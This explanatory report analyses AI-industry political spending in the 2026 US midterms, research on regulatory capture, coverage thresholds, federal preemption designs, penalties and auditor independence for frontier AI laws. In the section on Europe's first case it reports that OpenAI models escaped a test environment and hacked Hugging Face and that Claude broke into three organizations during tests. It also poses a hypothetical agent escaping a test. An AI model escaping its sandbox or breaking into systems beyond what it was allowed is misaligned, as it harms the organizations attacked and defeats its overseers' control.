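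Leading the Future lost some support because of the fight. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, canceled a second $25 million donation after employees objected. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson in October that he wouldn't give again. Meta's groups returned the $25 million in July and August, though Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and didn't link them to the primary. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The donors' behavior suggests he had a point, although as the defeated candidate he had reason to look for something positive in the result.

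### What the money bought

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%, but these rates are weak evidence of influence because a group can raise its rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. A group that backed 36 certain winners and lost seven of 12 close races would still have 41 wins out of 48, or 85%.

Candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and a model for the AI groups, won all 74 races in which they were favorites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). The AI networks avoided most close general elections, and Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to such races by late October. Leading the Future preferred primaries, where it thought money did more to make a candidate known, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent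 $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

Its biggest general-election effort failed. Two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million in South Carolina on the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", although Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Public First also spent heavily on candidates who lost. It spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques through a Republican primary in Alabama, and he lost in November (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). The most expensive failures had little to do with AI rules. The crypto industry spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million across the election, much of it in Texas, where his candidate for the Senate lost.

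These defeats don't prove that voters punished AI money. The Straits Times' *US midterms* describes a terrible year for Republicans, with a war in Iran and rising living costs. Most Republicans backed by either side of the AI industry lost. AI did matter to many voters, and two thirds told an exit poll that it would do society more harm than good. But their clearest verdict was on data centers, which they rejected in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Those votes affect cloud platforms and chipmakers at least as much as labs and have little to do with how strictly governments regulate new models.

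The ads gave voters little reason to think about AI policy. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", the movement behind President Trump. Another praised Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior".

Even a winning candidate may not act as the donors hoped. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then endorsed state AI rules that Leading the Future's funders oppose. McAdams also won, and says he wants "federal guardrails".

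Still, the spending could be a good investment for the industry. Leading the Future's $54 million is about what one lab would lose from a week's delay in the earlier example, so even a small chance of preventing a months-long review could justify the cost. Blocking a law is also easier than passing one. A bill must pass the House and the Senate and survive a possible veto, and most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster. A group that mainly wants no new duties can therefore succeed with a minority of friendly senators. But if it also wants to override state laws, it needs Congress to pass a bill and faces the same obstacles.

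### Would the law have been different?

Capture is harder to demonstrate than spending, because a researcher needs to know what law would have passed without the industry's influence. Suppose a law scores 5 on a ten-point scale of strictness, which is what the companies wanted, while the public would do best with 7. If legislators would have chosen 8 without the companies' influence, the companies weakened the law by three points. If they would have chosen 5 anyway, the lobbying had no effect on the law's strictness. If they would have chosen 2 because they didn't know what to require, the companies' advice made the law stricter and better, though still too weak.

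In all three histories, the same law passes and the same companies are satisfied. For this reason, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that a rule matching one group's wishes does not by itself establish regulatory capture. Four studies of AI policy approach the problem differently, but none can show what would have happened without industry influence.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts. The experts mainly feared that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favored some goals too heavily over others. They were less concerned that strict rules would shut out small rivals, the fear that dominates public debate about capture.

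| Channel of influence | Experts who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Officials' deference to high-status people | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting, the first channel in this table, is also the hardest to trace. If companies persuade legislators to consider transparency but never licensing, there is no licensing bill that researchers could observe them defeating.

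The counts are rough. Even if the 17 interviewees had been a random sample of experts, the share of all experts who would mention agenda-setting could be between about 64% and 99%, and the share who would mention media influence between about 18% and 67%. The interviews record what well-informed people believed in 2024, before the AI super PACs existed, and can't be used to measure how often the companies succeed.

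In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. They used 25 articles to test the list and 75 from Reuters to count how often each mechanism appeared. They found 249 instances, about two and a half per article. The most common types were attempts to shape public debate, and violations or disputed readings of existing laws on matters such as privacy and copyright. The most common argument in the companies' defense was that regulation stifles innovation.

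These numbers depend on what journalists cover, which includes copyright lawsuits but usually not quiet meetings with regulators. The list also includes conduct that isn't usually called capture, such as breaking a privacy law, which doesn't change the law. The claim that regulation stifles innovation can be self-serving and still be partly true, as the fall in startup deals after Europe's privacy law suggests. Birhane and colleagues want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which would require measuring how much of it occurs, but they state that they did not try to measure this.

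In one of their examples, Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI lab Mistral. France later sided with Mistral against binding duties for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. O may have influenced that position, but a French government that wanted a national champion in AI might have taken it without him.

### Who brings evidence to regulators

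US agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, then invite and consider public comments before finalizing it. In theory, companies could overwhelm officials with so much technical material that nobody else can keep up, which scholars call information capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in responses to 40 federal requests for comment on AI. They started with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing very short ones, mass mailings and files they couldn't use.

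Tran and colleagues found that, in comments of equal length, universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law than businesses did. Self-citation was common in every group, but a few organizations accounted for more than half of it. They conclude that companies probably don't capture regulators through public comments alone.

The conclusion is plausible, but comparing submissions at equal length leaves out their volume, which is part of the theory. If a company sends 40 pages with 40 citations and a university sends ten pages with 20, the company cites half as much per page but gives the official four times as much to read. Counting citations can also miss a company's most persuasive material, such as its own test results, which nobody else can check. Companies can also make their case in private, leaving nothing in the public file.

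The researchers used an AI model to extract the citations. In tests, it found 81% to 90% of references, depending on the type, and roughly a fifth of what it extracted was wrong. These errors matter little if they are similar for all groups.

Supplying evidence to an agency also does not always change its rule. Tran and colleagues review research that finds businesses have had disproportionate influence on final US rules in general. But in a study of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023, about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments they are rejecting, partly to protect the rule in court.

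### Safety language as a substitute for oversight

Companies can also influence regulators through safety research. Yew and Judge (2025), as summarized by Tran and colleagues, argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer regulators toward voluntary standards that suit the companies. For example, a lab might design a test of whether its model resists misuse, then persuade a regulator to accept the model's passing score instead of an inspection. The lab would then have chosen what the regulator looks at, even if the test is a good one.

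The Illinois liability shield, which would have rewarded developers for publishing an unenforceable safety plan, fits this account. But the bill failed, and voluntary safety work has also led to binding rules, as when California's SB 53 made safety frameworks compulsory. Yew and Judge discuss how safety claims can work but don't estimate how often they replace regulation and how often they lead to it.

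### Reverse regulatory capture

People who warn about capture can have money at stake too. If the public believes that the biggest labs are secretly behind every AI rule, legislators may pass no rules, which also suits part of the industry. Critics sometimes call the tactic of encouraging this belief reverse regulatory capture. McHugh, Sutton and colleagues report in *Big Tech goes down with GOP* that David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was still worried about capture by the top AI companies the day after the midterms. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who make a similar charge on behalf of startups, helped pay for the campaign against Bores.

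A warning that regulation would hurt competition can be correct even when it is self-interested. One way to judge it is to identify which competitor would lose, and through which provision. The warning is weak when applied to Illinois's law, which spares startups its heaviest duties. It is stronger when applied to OpenAI's proposed limits on the models federal agencies may use, which could exclude foreign open-weight models.

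Another test is whether the critic is equally suspicious when companies want weaker rules. Someone who fears industry influence should worry about a liability shield that a lab helped to promote, or the ten-year ban on state laws that the platforms lobbied for and Andreessen Horowitz supported, as much as about a licensing system. If companies are using their influence to weaken a law, as most of Wei and colleagues' experts feared they would, abandoning the law gives the companies what they wanted. Cutting rules makes sense only when those rules protect incumbents, and even then exempting small firms might be enough.

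Supporters of a badly written bill could abuse the accusation of reverse capture in the same way, by using it to dismiss every startup that complains, including those the bill would harm.

### Does competition with China require light rules?

Another common industry argument against regulation is that 50 sets of state rules would slow development and cause the United States to lose the AI race to China (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). If this is true, light rules could be in the public interest even though they also make the companies richer.

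In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the idea the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on the assumptions that speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation seriously slows companies down, and that a less regulated country ends up safer.

He counters the first by pointing out that the performance gap between leading American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This is good evidence that a lead doesn't last, but it doesn't show that speed is worthless. The gap closed by about half a percentage point a month, so at that rate a one-month delay to every American release would have cut the remaining 2-point lead by about a quarter. Whether that matters depends on what a country can do with a lead of a few months. The figures also cover only models that the public can test, and delaying public releases would not stop American labs from using stronger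 models internally.

On the second assumption, Abiri argues that clear rules often help innovation because they reduce uncertainty, and that investors prefer regulated markets. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental law, which has generally had small effects on competitiveness. The retreat of American investors from EU startups after the GDPR gives some reason to doubt his argument, though that law is a poor guide to rules that cover only a few frontier labs.

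Abiri's third objection is that deregulation makes a country less secure. In the near term, weak rules make cyberattacks and large-scale disinformation easier, and later they could help small groups build biological weapons. In the long run, countries that race each other may deploy systems they can't control. If Chinese developers catch up within months anyway, deregulation gives the United States only a short lead and leaves both countries exposed to the same dangers. This is Abiri's strongest point, though it applies only to rules that reduce those dangers. A law that only added paperwork would slow development somewhat without improving security.

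People who cite competition with China as a reason for light regulation also exaggerate how free Chinese companies are. Since 2023, China has required providers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the government before launch. The rules deal heavily with political content, so they aren't a model for preventing accidents, but China's progress shows that a country can require approval before release and still close most of the gap with the United States.

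American companies use the threat from China to support very different policies. The labs and Nvidia, for example, disagree on chip exports, and each side says its policy would keep America ahead. The China argument didn't help Republicans much in 2026. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology clients, told Miller and colleagues that "'beat China' did not resonate at all" in places where the party needed it to.

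## Deciding which companies and which governments a rule covers

A strict safety law can protect a dominant firm from smaller rivals only if it burdens those rivals too. Legislators largely decide whether it does when they write the coverage threshold, and the result can depend on one number and on whether "and" or "or" joins the criteria. They must also decide whether states may add their own rules, which has been the bigger dispute in Washington.

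### Where the lines are

Under the American frontier AI laws, a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" and has some light duties. If the company is also large enough, it has heavier ones. The table shows what counts as large enough.

| Law or bill | Operations used in training | Revenue | Spending on AI | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million | – | Previous year |
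| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | $500 million | – | Previous year |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | $500 million | – | One year |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | 10²⁵ | – | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | 10²⁶ | $50 million | **and** $1 billion | Previous 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | 10²⁶ | $5 billion | **and** $10 billion | Previous 36 months |
| Massachusetts, proposed House amendment | 10²⁶ | $500 million from AI | **or** $1 billion | Previous year |

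The California figures come from the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the federal figures come from a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Massachusetts row comes from the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*, which is only a proposal.

The FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold counts three years of spending, so a company can meet it by spending about $333 million a year, compared with California's annual threshold of $500 million. The bill's revenue test works out at less than $17 million a year. The June draft had used California's test, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. In July the sponsors therefore extended the bill to some much smaller companies, but they reserved the heaviest duty, continuous assessment by a licensed evaluator, for the very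 large ones.

Suppose three companies have each trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, and their finances have been steady for three years. Would they face the heavier duties?

| Company | California, New York, Illinois | FRONTIER Act | Massachusetts amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab with no revenue that spends $2 billion a year on AI | No | No | Yes |
| A startup with $100 million in revenue that spends $400 million a year on AI | No | Yes | No |
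| A bank with $50 billion in revenue, none of it from AI, that spends $200 million a year on AI | Yes | No | No |

Each test covers different companies. Revenue shows fairly well whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the company's models are, because a lab may spend billions of dollars developing the most capable model before it sells anything.

New York's original test would have covered such a lab. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, except universities doing academic research, according to JD Supra. The final version used California's revenue test instead. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that this change narrowed the group with the heaviest duties. California's legislators had already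 raised that test's revenue threshold in response to opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

### What an exemption does to the small rival

In the earlier example, a compliance cost of $50 million a year could drive out a small rival with $100 million in revenue. If the rule exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the rival doesn't pay that cost, and the large firm loses its chance to gain from the rule.

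The exemption creates a new problem because a company can end up worse off by growing just past the line. Suppose, as in the same example, that a company keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar of revenue. If its revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million, it makes about $1 million more but then owes $50 million. It would need revenue of about $583 million to be as well off as it was just below the line.

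A company that doubles its revenue every year would get past this nuisance in less than three months, but one growing by 10% a year would need about 19 months. The slower company couldn't solve the problem by splitting in two, because California and the FRONTIER Act both count affiliates' revenue together, but it might hold back sales or sell itself to a platform that already pays for compliance. Such a sale would be an unfortunate result for a rule meant to protect competition, since a company with nearly $500 million in revenue has a better chance than most of becoming a serious rival.

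Several small steps do less damage than one big one. Suppose that every frontier developer pays $5 million, large ones pay another $15 million and very large ones another $30 million. A company that enters the large tier then needs only $25 million in extra revenue to cover the added cost, instead of $83 million with one big step. The FRONTIER Act has steps like these, though nobody knows yet what each would cost.

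The measuring period matters too, because AI companies can grow quickly. California uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a lab whose revenue rose from $400 million in 2027 to $4 billion in 2028 would have only the lighter duties until January 2029. The FRONTIER Act applies its test every month. After the Act's first year, a company that becomes large has 90 days to publish its safety framework.

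### What a computing threshold misses

Legislators like to measure models by computing power because developers can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can guess it reasonably well. California's law directs state officials to aim for definitions with these advantages when they recommend changes. But computing power measures the effort that went into a model, and as training gets cheaper, it becomes a less reliable sign of danger in two opposite ways.

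As chips get cheaper, smaller companies can cross a fixed threshold for training compute. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same run costs about $35 million four years later, and many more companies can afford it.

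Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let capable models fall below the threshold. If a dangerous ability takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations today and researchers halve that number every year, a developer could produce it with 5 × 10²⁵ operations in three years and not count as a frontier developer.

The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official correct only the first of these errors, because the official could raise the thresholds but not lower them. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature has to enact them. The legislature seems to expect that changes will be needed, since one of its findings in SB 53 is that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need another law.

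A company can also start from a model that somebody else trained. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law doesn't cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. This spares thousands of small businesses. But a startup could download an open-weight model above the threshold and remove its safeguards with 10²³ operations of further training. California's definition depends on how much computing the developer itself has used, so the startup appears not to be covered, even though its version is more dangerous than the original.

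New York's original bill partly addressed copycat labs by covering models that a developer had trained on a larger model's output at a computing cost of more than $5 million. The final version adopts California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and California's definition has no such provision. The removal matters less because, under the original bill, a copycat lab would have had duties only if it had also spent more than $100 million on computing in total.

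Computing done when a model is used doesn't count toward the threshold either. An AI model often does better on a hard problem if it can work for longer or many copies work together. Suppose a lab trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 10²⁶ to run thousands of copies on a single research project. The lab would not be a frontier developer under California's law or the FRONTIER Act, even if the copies together outperformed a model above the threshold.

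The EU handles such cases by letting the European Commission place a model in the systemic-risk tier because of its capabilities or reach, even if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. This discretion closes some gaps, but it makes developers less sure in advance whether they are covered, and companies can lobby the officials who decide.

### Do the thresholds reach startups?

David Sacks complained that the lower computing threshold in Anthropic's draft bill could cover much of Silicon Valley. He has a point about the threshold, because a run of 10²⁵ operations on the chips in the example above costs only about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can easily pay.

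Whether that hurts the startup depends on what developers above the threshold must do. In California, a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must publish a report on each new model, listing the developer's website and contact details and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions. One employee could probably write this in a day. The developer must also report serious safety incidents, but most startups would rarely have any. A low threshold would hurt startups much more if it triggered expensive tests and audits. The objection therefore applies more strongly to the EU's systemic-risk tier, which has no revenue test, than to any of the American laws.

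Legislators who exempt small companies accept some risk to the public for the sake of competition. Small companies can't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so they may have less reason than large ones to be careful. The exemption is easiest to defend while small companies can't afford to train models near the frontier.

Exempting smaller companies doesn't always satisfy a rule's opponents. In 2026 Utah considered a bill with the same two thresholds as California's law. The White House told the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Since the bill already exempted startups, the administration was probably less worried about them than opposed to any state regulation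 of frontier AI.

### A ceiling, a floor or a freeze

Congress can displace state laws in several ways. Suppose laws range in strictness from 0 to 10, the strictest state's law is at 7, and Congress passes a national law at 5. A lab that sells the same model everywhere must meet the strictest rule that applies to it, unless it is willing to give up that state's customers.

| | Ceiling | Floor | Three-year freeze |
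|---|---|---|---|
| Strictness a nationwide lab must meet | 5 | 7 | 5, then whatever the states require by that time |
| A developer below the national threshold | No duties, and states can't add any | States can still add duties | No duties for three years |
| Who gains most | Large developers, and investors in small ones | People who want more protection than Congress provides | Developers that expect to profit most from the next few releases |

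A floor doesn't help the lab, because it already had to meet 7 before Congress acted. A ceiling lowers the requirement by two points and blocks anything the states would have added later. If Congress set its law at 8 instead, the lab would be worse off than before under either design, and a ceiling would only protect it from a state that later wanted 9. So a lab's support for a ceiling should depend on how strict it expects Congress to be.

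Platforms would also gain if Congress overrode state rules on how companies use AI. Chipmakers have little at stake under any of the three designs.

The Obernolte–Trahan proposal in the House went through all three designs in less than six months. The June draft proposed a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the national transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years, so Congress would have had to renegotiate both the freeze and the duties.

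Bullock expected courts to read that clause broadly. The Supreme Court had struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same logic, a state couldn't keep a rule on building AI by calling it a rule on selling AI. Bullock thought the freeze would almost certainly have overridden a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly many states' rules on chatbots for children.

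He was even more worried about the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as AI becomes more capable. He would have accepted a one-for-one trade, in which national duties on transparency, audits and incident reports replace only state duties on the same subjects.

The bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July came close to that trade. It barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those three areas, but left them free to protect children and to regulate companies that use AI. However, the bar had no expiry date. The word "new" also invited litigation, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office shows that the sponsors were aiming at the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois.

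The national duties applied only above 10²⁶ operations, but the bar on state rules protected every AI developer, whatever its size. A developer that trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would have had no national duties, and no state could have required it to publish a safety plan or hire an auditor. If better training methods made such models dangerous, only Congress could have closed the gap, because the Commerce Department couldn't lower the threshold. Small developers and their investors would have gained more from this gap, relative to their size, than OpenAI or Google.

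On November 19, Trahan published an outline that replaced the bar on state laws with a national minimum that states could exceed, which would let California cover the developer at 9 × 10²⁵. It would be hard to decide which state laws are "more protective" than the national one, as Broadband Breakfast points out. Suppose the national law requires one audit a year by a licensed auditor, and a state requires two a year by any auditor the company chooses. Either rule could be more protective, and a court might take years to decide which is.

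With a floor, the industry also wouldn't get the main thing it wanted in exchange for national duties. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the change, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, four short of the number needed to end a filibuster, so the bill will need some Republican votes. At a panel in December, a state legislator and a privacy advocate both doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

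### The industry's case against fifty rulebooks

Companies argue that the burden of complying with differing state laws outweighs the protection those laws provide. Rep. Erin Houchin, who supported the June draft, warned of "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. State laws can also contradict one another. Matt Schruers of CCIA cited online safety laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they need to do it, Keith reports. A floor wouldn't solve that problem, because both laws might count as more protective.

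He is right that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. If a legal review costs $20,000 per state, a company with $5 million in revenue that operates in all 50 spends 20% of that revenue on reviews. But most small businesses use AI rather than build it, and the July bill left the rules on using AI to the states, so the bill would have done little for them.

CCIA's best-known estimate has the same weakness. Its chief economist expects the federal government to save roughly $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast. If the government collects about 17 cents of each extra dollar the economy produces, that much revenue requires about $3.3 trillion of extra output, or around $330 billion a year, which is roughly 1% of the American economy.

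State laws could cost that much only if they discouraged businesses of every kind from using AI, and requiring safety reports from half a dozen labs couldn't do that. Nearly the whole result therefore comes from CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity. If state laws slowed adoption half as much as CCIA assumes, the tax gain would fall by about half. The estimate also leaves out any harm the laws prevent, and it covers state AI laws in general, so it can't support a bill that displaces only the ones on catastrophic risk.

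Schruers said the goal is a consistent national approach, not preemption. States can provide some of that consistency themselves. California's law allows the state to accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, so that a developer files one report instead of two. Because this doesn't lower the standard, it doesn't help a company whose real objection is to the standard itself.

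## Auditors, penalties and liability

A rule can cover the right companies and still fail if breaking it costs less than following it. This is a particular danger with frontier AI because the developer knows far more about its models than any official, and giving an honest warning can delay its next launch.

### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard condition in 1968. A penalty deters a company that cares only about profit if

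chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

If a company can save $50 million a year by skipping required tests and has a one-in-five chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $250 million to deter it.

California's penalty is much smaller. SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, for example for failing to report an incident or to follow its own safety framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes. A developer counts as large only if it has at least $500 million in annual revenue, so one fine costs it at most 0.2% of a year's sales.

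Earlier proposals had tougher penalties. Legislators cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. The vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The table shows the largest gain that each maximum would deter if a company had a one-in-five chance of getting caught.

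| Penalty | Maximum | Largest gain it deters |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $200,000 |
| Illinois SB 315, one later violation | $3 million | $600,000 |
| SB 1047, first violation, with $1.5 billion of computing | $150 million | $30 million |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting a year | $365 million | $73 million |
| EU AI Act, company with $50 billion in revenue | $1.5 billion | $300 million |

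Under the AI Act, the EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act uses turnover from the previous financial year, so the maximum fine lags behind revenue at a fast-growing company like Anthropic. A fine in 2026 could not exceed about $140 million, because Anthropic had less than $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025. If its fourth quarter of 2026 matches its third, a fine in 2027 could reach $1.5 billion.

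A fine based on turnover also affects platforms and labs differently. A platform with $400 billion in revenue, most of it from advertising or cloud computing, would risk a $12 billion fine over a model that might earn it only a small part of that.

The FRONTIER Act's fine applies to each day that a violation lasts. A lab that saves $50 million a year by skipping tests gains about $137,000 a day. A fine of $1 million a day deters that if the chance of detection is above 14%. But if each week of delay costs a lab $50 million, as in the earlier example, the lab gains about $7 million a day by launching before the required report is ready. The fine would not deter that even if detection were certain.

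Companies that break the rules risk more than fines. A court can order them to comply, and bad publicity may drive away cautious customers. The threat of that publicity can deter a violation that a $1 million fine would not, but publicity also hurts companies that report their own accidents.

### Getting companies to report

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and does minor damage. Reporting the escape would cost the lab $20 million in lost sales and legal work. If the lab says nothing, there is a one-in-five chance that the escape becomes public anyway, and the lab then loses the same $20 million and pays a fine for hiding it. With a $1 million fine, silence costs $4.2 million on average, so the lab stays silent. The fine would have to exceed $80 million for reporting to cost less than silence.

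A regulator can also reduce what firms lose by reporting incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a critique of the FRONTIER Act from the Canary Institute, points out that people in aviation who promptly report a near miss almost always escape discipline. A similar rule for AI could waive penalties for the reported incident while still letting victims sue, but firms could still lose sales.

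The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, including a loss of control that harmed nobody. But as the critique points out, it specifies little about what a report must contain and gives the Commerce Department no power to demand documents or testimony afterward.

### Europe's first case

In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, and it may soon have its first case. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into three organizations during tests. A testing partner had misconfigured the environment, leaving Claude with real internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

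The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests for information each and received their replies on November 24. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies.

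The case may depend on whether the AI Act applies to testing. The Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already disputing its reach in October. But Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the dangers of developing them, so the Commission could treat the break-ins as a failure of risk assessment. If the lawyers who doubt that the Act covers testing are right, even a 3% fine won't deter carelessness in testing, which is when a lab first learns what a new model can do.

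Politics may also weaken the threat of fines. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and a fine could start a trade dispute. If companies think there is only an even chance that the Commission would dare to impose a $1.5 billion fine, the penalty they expect falls by half.

### Who picks the auditor?

An outside auditor can raise the chance of detection only if it reports what it finds. The best evidence on when auditors do this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when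 59% actually did.

For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other technicians repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Repeating a smoke measurement is also much easier than checking an estimate of the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon.

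Finance offers similar evidence. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, studied the credit-rating company Standard & Poor's. In 1974 it began charging companies to rate their bonds, a few years after its rival Moody's did. Until then its ratings had been lower than Moody's for the same bonds, but afterward they rose to match.

Becker's condition applies to auditors too. Suppose a lab pays its auditor $5 million a year, and the auditor hopes to keep the work for five more years. If an honest, harsh report gives it an even chance of losing the client, that report costs it $12.5 million on average. If the auditor's license is worth $50 million and a lenient report has a 10% chance of costing it that license, leniency costs $5 million on average, so a selfish auditor would be lenient. If the regulator repeated enough of the work to raise that chance above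 25%, the auditor would do better to be honest. If the regulator assigned auditors at random, a harsh report would not lose the auditor any clients.

American rules and proposals mostly leave the choice to the developer.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Who licenses | What the outsider checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Nobody | Compliance with the law |
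| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Developer | Developer | Nobody | Compliance with the developer's own framework |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Developer, from licensed organizations | Developer | Commerce Department | Whether precautions are adequate |
| Voluntary access at Anthropic and OpenAI | Developer | Private agreement | Nobody | Whatever the two sides agree |

Illinois forbids a developer and its auditor to hold a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). These rules stop the most blatant abuses, but a developer that dislikes its audit can still hire a different auditor the next year. Bullock predicts that auditors will compete to cause their clients the least trouble. He doesn't blame the law's drafters, because he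 thinks no state has the capacity to run a complex auditing system for companies based elsewhere.

The supply of auditors is another problem. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to combine expertise in frontier AI with audit experience and financial independence. An earlier version of SB 53 would have delayed audits until 2030 to give the profession time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

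The FRONTIER Act goes further and would require the largest companies to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", or verifier, that reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The Commerce Department could order extra assessments to check a verifier's findings, much as the technicians in Gujarat repeated measurements. The department would also have to revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier had approved proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

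Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted this system, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a statute. Germer (2026) counters in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight will begin too late unless verification is truly independent and records are made as events happen.

Verifiers would have few clients, which is a serious weakness. The Canary Institute estimates in its critique that only about five companies would need a verifier, so a verifier that offended one lab could lose a fifth of its market. If only two verifiers had licenses, the Commerce Department might hesitate to revoke either one.

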